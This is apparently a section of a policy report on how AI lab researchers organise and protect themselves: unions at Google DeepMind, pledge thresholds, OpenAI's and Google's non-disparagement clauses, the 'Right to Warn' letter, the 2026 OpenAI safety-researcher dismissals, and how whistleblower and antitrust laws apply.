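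Some of Google's American staff founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021 and opened it to contractors as well as employees. Alphabet does not recognise the union and has no duty to bargain with it, although WIRED credits it with negotiating agreements for some of Google's contractors. For Google's own engineers, it works more like a permanent campaign whose members pay dues. It can help people who get into trouble and keep activists in touch, but it cannot force Google to make an agreement.

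Few American technology workers belong to unions. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of people in computing and mathematical jobs are members, compared with about 10 per cent of other workers.

### The case for unionising safety researchers

Several labs have hired researchers worried about safety by promising precautions that the labs later weakened or dropped. A researcher who threatens to leave over this and then stays will be less convincing the second time. Supporters of a union think it could make the threat on behalf of everyone and keep making it, because its members would still be at the lab after the dispute. It could also negotiate protections in advance, including severance pay, shares that continue to vest during a strike, and a rule against dismissal without good cause.

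Some of DeepMind's organisers add that researchers should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI has made them replaceable. They hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will do the same. One organiser told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to their chief executive, but that some had become interested in organising, particularly over who controls the company. The organiser also thought Americans in the industry worried more about human extinction than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union.

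Economists often criticise unions as cartels that raise the price of labour and reduce an industry's output. People who think AI development endangers everyone might welcome lower output, but a union, like a walkout, would have to cover rival labs to achieve it.

A more practical problem is that unions take a long time to form. Google amended its Pentagon contract within hours of the April letter, whereas the DeepMind unions will have spent most of a year getting to a ballot. A union can't respond to a sudden decision unless it already exists. This is a reason to start early, but a new union would be of little help to anyone who expects the most dangerous models within months.

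High pay makes strikes harder to fund. If members pay 1 per cent of their salaries in dues, a year of dues will replace everyone's salary for less than four days, however much they earn. It will not replace their shares, which may be worth far more. The union could instead ask only a few members to strike. In a union of 600, the same money would support 20 strikers for about 110 days. If those 20 ran the training of the next model, their absence might hurt the company more than a short strike by everybody.

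### Whose union would it be?

A union has to represent everyone in its bargaining unit, and those workers may want different things. The earlier drive across Google's UK offices grew out of the mass layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay, reorganisations and disciplinary procedures, according to Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. The DeepMind drive began with concerns about weapons, and neither drive set out to slow AI development.

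Safety researchers could not easily avoid this by forming a small union of their own. When the Central Arbitration Committee decides on a bargaining unit in Britain, it gives priority to effective management and tries to avoid small, fragmented units, so it would probably put safety staff in with their colleagues. If 60 of the 1,200 people at DeepMind in London worked on safety, they would have 5 per cent of the votes. Their colleagues on Gemini might support a right to refuse military work, but would be much less likely to vote for a slowdown that reduced the value of their shares or put their jobs at risk.

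The British union Unite opposed nuclear weapons in principle but also represented workers who built Britain's nuclear submarines. In 2016 it supported replacing the submarines until a government could guarantee those workers other jobs. A union at an AI lab could face a similar conflict if its founders wanted less capabilities work but most of its members depended on that work for a living. Protection against layoffs caused by automation might help, because it would give the lab less reason to hand its research over to AI. But it could equally become a promise to keep every capabilities researcher employed.

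Safety researchers who doubt that a union would share their aims could instead sign a common pledge to resign if their lab crossed certain red lines, and let a third party decide when it had. They would not need a bargaining unit or a ballot, and would avoid the limits on what an employer must discuss. But they would lose most of the legal protection, and they would have to agree on red lines serious enough to resign over but not so extreme that resigning would come too late. The employer would also have a strong incentive to look for ways to continue without technically crossing them.

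## How employers raise the cost of taking part

Whether researchers sign a letter, join a union or pledge to resign, they deal with an employer that wrote their contracts, controls their shares and can dismiss them. A threshold protects signers from making a sacrifice that achieves nothing, but not from a manager who punishes them for signing. Let *d* be the average cost of that punishment, which a signer risks whether or not the pledge takes effect. The gain from signing a conditional pledge is then

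*v* × P(*k* = *T* − 1) − *c* × P(*k* ≥ *T* − 1) − *d*.

Among the 100 researchers deciding whether to refuse work on a project, the pessimist gained 0.05 by signing. Suppose managers can see the list, and the pessimist fears a 2 per cent chance of being dismissed, which would be a loss of 3. Then *d* is 0.06, which is more than the gain from signing. So an employer can stop hesitant people from signing with quite a small threat, if they believe it.

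### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also could not reveal that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned.

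Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He believed refusing would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later valued his stake at about $1.7 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $17,000, which few people would pay to criticise a former employer.

OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat was enough as long as departing employees believed it. Tabarrok's bonus is likewise meant to work without anyone having to pay it. The secrecy also kept departing employees from learning how many others objected. Their silence could look like contentment, and current employees could not find out what they would have to sign until they left.

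Altman wrote on 18 May that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to take back equity or stop former staff from selling it. In two cases she reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign. Somebody at OpenAI had designed the terms to pressure people who were leaving, though Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely.

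On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept his equity. One objector usually achieves little, but he had not signed the agreement, so he was free to talk about the terms he had refused. Losing him put far less pressure on OpenAI than the terms becoming public.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

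On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
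2. To set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To let current and former staff raise them in public too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

None of the signers gave their name while working at a company they wanted to criticise. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, and seven of the thirteen gave their names. Five still worked at a lab. The four at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name but said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer.

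The labs have gone furthest on the first request. OpenAI had already dropped its clause. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October it added a similar rule to its safety policy. On the second request, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic set up a way to report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. California law now requires every large frontier developer to have an internal channel, though that channel need not lead to an independent expert body.

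It is hard to check whether companies meet the third request, but staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have criticised their employers by name throughout 2026. No frontier lab appears to have accepted the fourth. Companies have a legitimate reason to resist it, because an employee who misjudged a danger could publish details that help attackers or competitors. But without it, employers can in many cases lawfully dismiss a researcher who makes evidence public after their warnings go unanswered.

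### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Google kept its non-disparagement clause for more than two years after the scandal over OpenAI's. Sofia Liguori, who disclosed the clause, had joined DeepMind in May 2023. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that she learned more about Google's cloud contract with Israel while on maternity leave and began to raise it with colleagues in August 2025. A senior manager refused to let her discuss it at a team meeting. When she posted news articles on internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

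Liguori signed the April 2026 letter against classified work. After Google took the Pentagon contract, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday before formally resigning on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her, as someone who objected to what Google was already selling, with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

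She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Dismissal ends a salary, but a lawsuit can take someone's savings and last for years. The clause was in her contract from the start, so she did not have Kokotajlo's option of refusing to sign when leaving.

Other researchers in Britain then checked their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens discussed the clause in a group set up for the purpose, and some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) credits Liguori with inspiring them. A shared clause is unusually well suited to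 collective action because every employee who has signed it loses something, including those who don't object to military work.

Google partly backed down within about two weeks. It removed the restriction from new contracts, and an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google left existing contracts unchanged, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers still want them amended.

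They have good reason to, because Google also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise seven years later. If Google sued someone who had relied on the assurance, an English court might hold Google to it, but Google might be able to withdraw it for the future by giving notice. The assurance also covers only people who have left, so someone who wants to criticise Google and keep their job gains nothing from it.

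DeepMind also uses noncompete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival after they leave, reportedly for up to a year. Abdullahi explains in *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* that British courts enforce these clauses if they are reasonable, but California doesn't allow them, and some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California. OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft in 2023, but people bound by noncompetes can't credibly threaten to go straight to a rival.

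### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people, whom the Wall Street Journal named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the July letter used in its title.

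OpenAI said it fired the three employees because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the information allegedly went to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

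A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. With their posts on X, it gives a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
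- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and, she says, failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed and had senior support.

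All three deny leaking material for an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (KSL, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but gave no details.

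*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, but nobody else has published a record of the conversation. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, which rules they broke or whether those rules were written down at the time. The researchers concede that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. They also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

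All three had warned about AI on X in September. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The timing gives reason to suspect retaliation but doesn't show that it happened. Other OpenAI researchers, such as Leo Gao and Daniel Selsam, have publicly criticised the company or its industry, and there are no reports of OpenAI dismissing them. The three may also have broken a rule in a way that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. Only the evidence from its internal investigation could settle that.

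Colleagues had even less information than this when they decided whether to react. Forlini describes arguments inside the company and on social media, and Wang urged employees to "take a stand now". There is no public sign that employees made a joint demand or resigned over the dismissals. In November 2023, by contrast, executives helped staff organise, and staff had a share sale to save. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

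Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have had this effect even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them. Unless a company explains exactly what somebody did wrong, other employees don't know what to avoid, so careful people stay away from anything similar, which here includes candid conversations with outside safety experts. The same employees may also be less willing to sign the next letter, even though signing one has nothing to do with confidential information.

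### What whistleblower laws cover

Several laws limit what a lab can do to an employee who reports a danger. The table simplifies them.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Does it protect refusing to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier lab employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate | No |
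| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected illegality | Public authorities or managers | Only if the work would break the law |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Suspected illegality, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers or public bodies | Yes, if the work itself is illegal or dangerous in this way |
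| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer, authorities and sometimes the public | No |
| British employment law | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and cover-ups | The employer or a regulator, and the press in limited cases | No |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 but has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the older law.

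SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak for talking to METR, even if everything he says is true, because METR is a private organisation and the act does not list such organisations among the recipients it covers. The act might help any of the three who had reported a catastrophic danger to a manager and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal. None of them has publicly described making such a report.

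British law would give Liguori uncertain protection. It voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so Google could not have enforced its clause against such a disclosure. But objecting to a lawful contract as immoral isn't reporting a crime. Liguori could argue that Google was helping to commit a crime in Gaza, though she would need reasonable grounds for believing it. Because she went to the press, she would also have to meet stricter conditions than someone who wrote to a regulator.

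US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who tell the federal government or their employer about a breach of federal law, a security weakness or a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and back pay, and an employer could not remove these rights by contract. There is no public sign that Congress has passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it does.

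Even that bill would do little for a walkout. Whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information, but researchers who stop work together may have nothing secret to reveal. New York law comes closest to protecting them, since each could claim to be refusing dangerous work. But each would have to show that their work posed a substantial and specific danger, and there is no known ruling on whether training a frontier model does. A general wish for the industry to slow down would hardly be enough. American labour law protects joint stoppages, but more reliably when they concern the workers' own conditions than a product.

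Researchers could report a danger under SB 53 and then refuse to work until the lab dealt with it. If the lab dismissed them, it would have to prove that it would have dismissed them even without the report. It could probably do that quite easily by pointing out that they had stopped working.

### Agreements across rival labs

A walkout at seven competing labs is meant to reduce the output of all seven. Agreements with that effect are suspect under competition law, and their legal treatment depends mostly on who makes them.

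American antitrust law gives workers broad freedom to act together. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt from antitrust law if it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with businesses. In 1982 the Court ruled that a federal law against injunctions in labour disputes covered dockworkers who refused to load ships for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. That ruling helps workers who walk out for political reasons, but in another case that year the Court ruled that a similar refusal was an illegal boycott under labour law.

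Workers' exemption from antitrust law has limits. In 1945 the Supreme Court denied it to a New York electricians' union that had joined manufacturers and contractors in shutting competitors out of the city. If a lab funded a walkout in the hope of slowing its rivals, the signers might lose the exemption too. Self-employed consultants are also at risk, because the law may treat them as businesses. In 1990 the Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more.

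Companies have much less freedom to coordinate. An agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to train fewer models would restrict output among competitors, and could be illegal even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its members should not compete on price because competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a defendant could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. Labs can agree on testing methods or share accident reports with less legal risk, since courts weigh the benefits of such arrangements against any harm to competition. An agreement to slow down would carry much less legal risk if a law allowed it.

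Balesni's work shows that it can be hard to tell whether researchers or their employers are making an agreement. Researchers at several labs who promise one another not to build models that nobody can monitor are workers refusing a type of work. The promise becomes an agreement among competitors if they negotiate it on behalf of their employers, as Balesni seems to have been doing. The distinction is even harder to make when signers run research departments or own large stakes in their companies. European competition law makes a similar distinction, treating employees as part of the business they work for. No court has applied any of these rules to a pledge by AI researchers.

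Antitrust law can also protect people who walk out. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies end agreements not to recruit one another's staff. By the same principle, labs are not allowed to agree with one another to refuse jobs to people who took part in a walkout, though each lab may decide on its own not to hire them.

### Lawyers, published policies and other remedies

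A legal-defence fund lowers *d* for everyone who might sign, including people who never use it, because an employer has less to gain from threatening somebody who can afford to fight. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, gave the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter free advice. Funding matters most in Britain, where employment tribunals seldom order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs. In California, SB 53 lets an employee who wins recover legal costs.

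A fund could more easily afford to cover lawyers' fees than lost equity. A fund that had promised to replace the equity of 20 people in Kokotajlo's position would have needed $34 million, without knowing whether OpenAI would carry out its threat. A contract protects shares better if it prevents anyone from taking them back once they have vested and lets former staff sell on the same terms as current staff. In June 2024, after former employees complained, OpenAI promised equal access to its share sales.

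Researchers can also reduce the risk by not going first or alone. Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, runs an information escrow where people store what they know in encrypted form. Its lawyers look for others with similar concerns so that the group can come forward together. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's union organisers instead drew on the "faceless" Serbian student movement, which had no recognised leader for anyone to single out.

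In the summer of 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, another non-profit, began campaigning for labs to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was then the only frontier lab to have done so. Staff can read a published policy before they join, and outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. But OpenAI's published policy did not prevent the dispute over the October dismissals, which was about how researchers may share information in their normal work. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

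There is very little evidence of how often AI researchers use any of these protections. The labs don't routinely publish how many reports reach their hotlines, and support groups keep their clients' names secret. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about lab employees' reports under the act every year from 2027.
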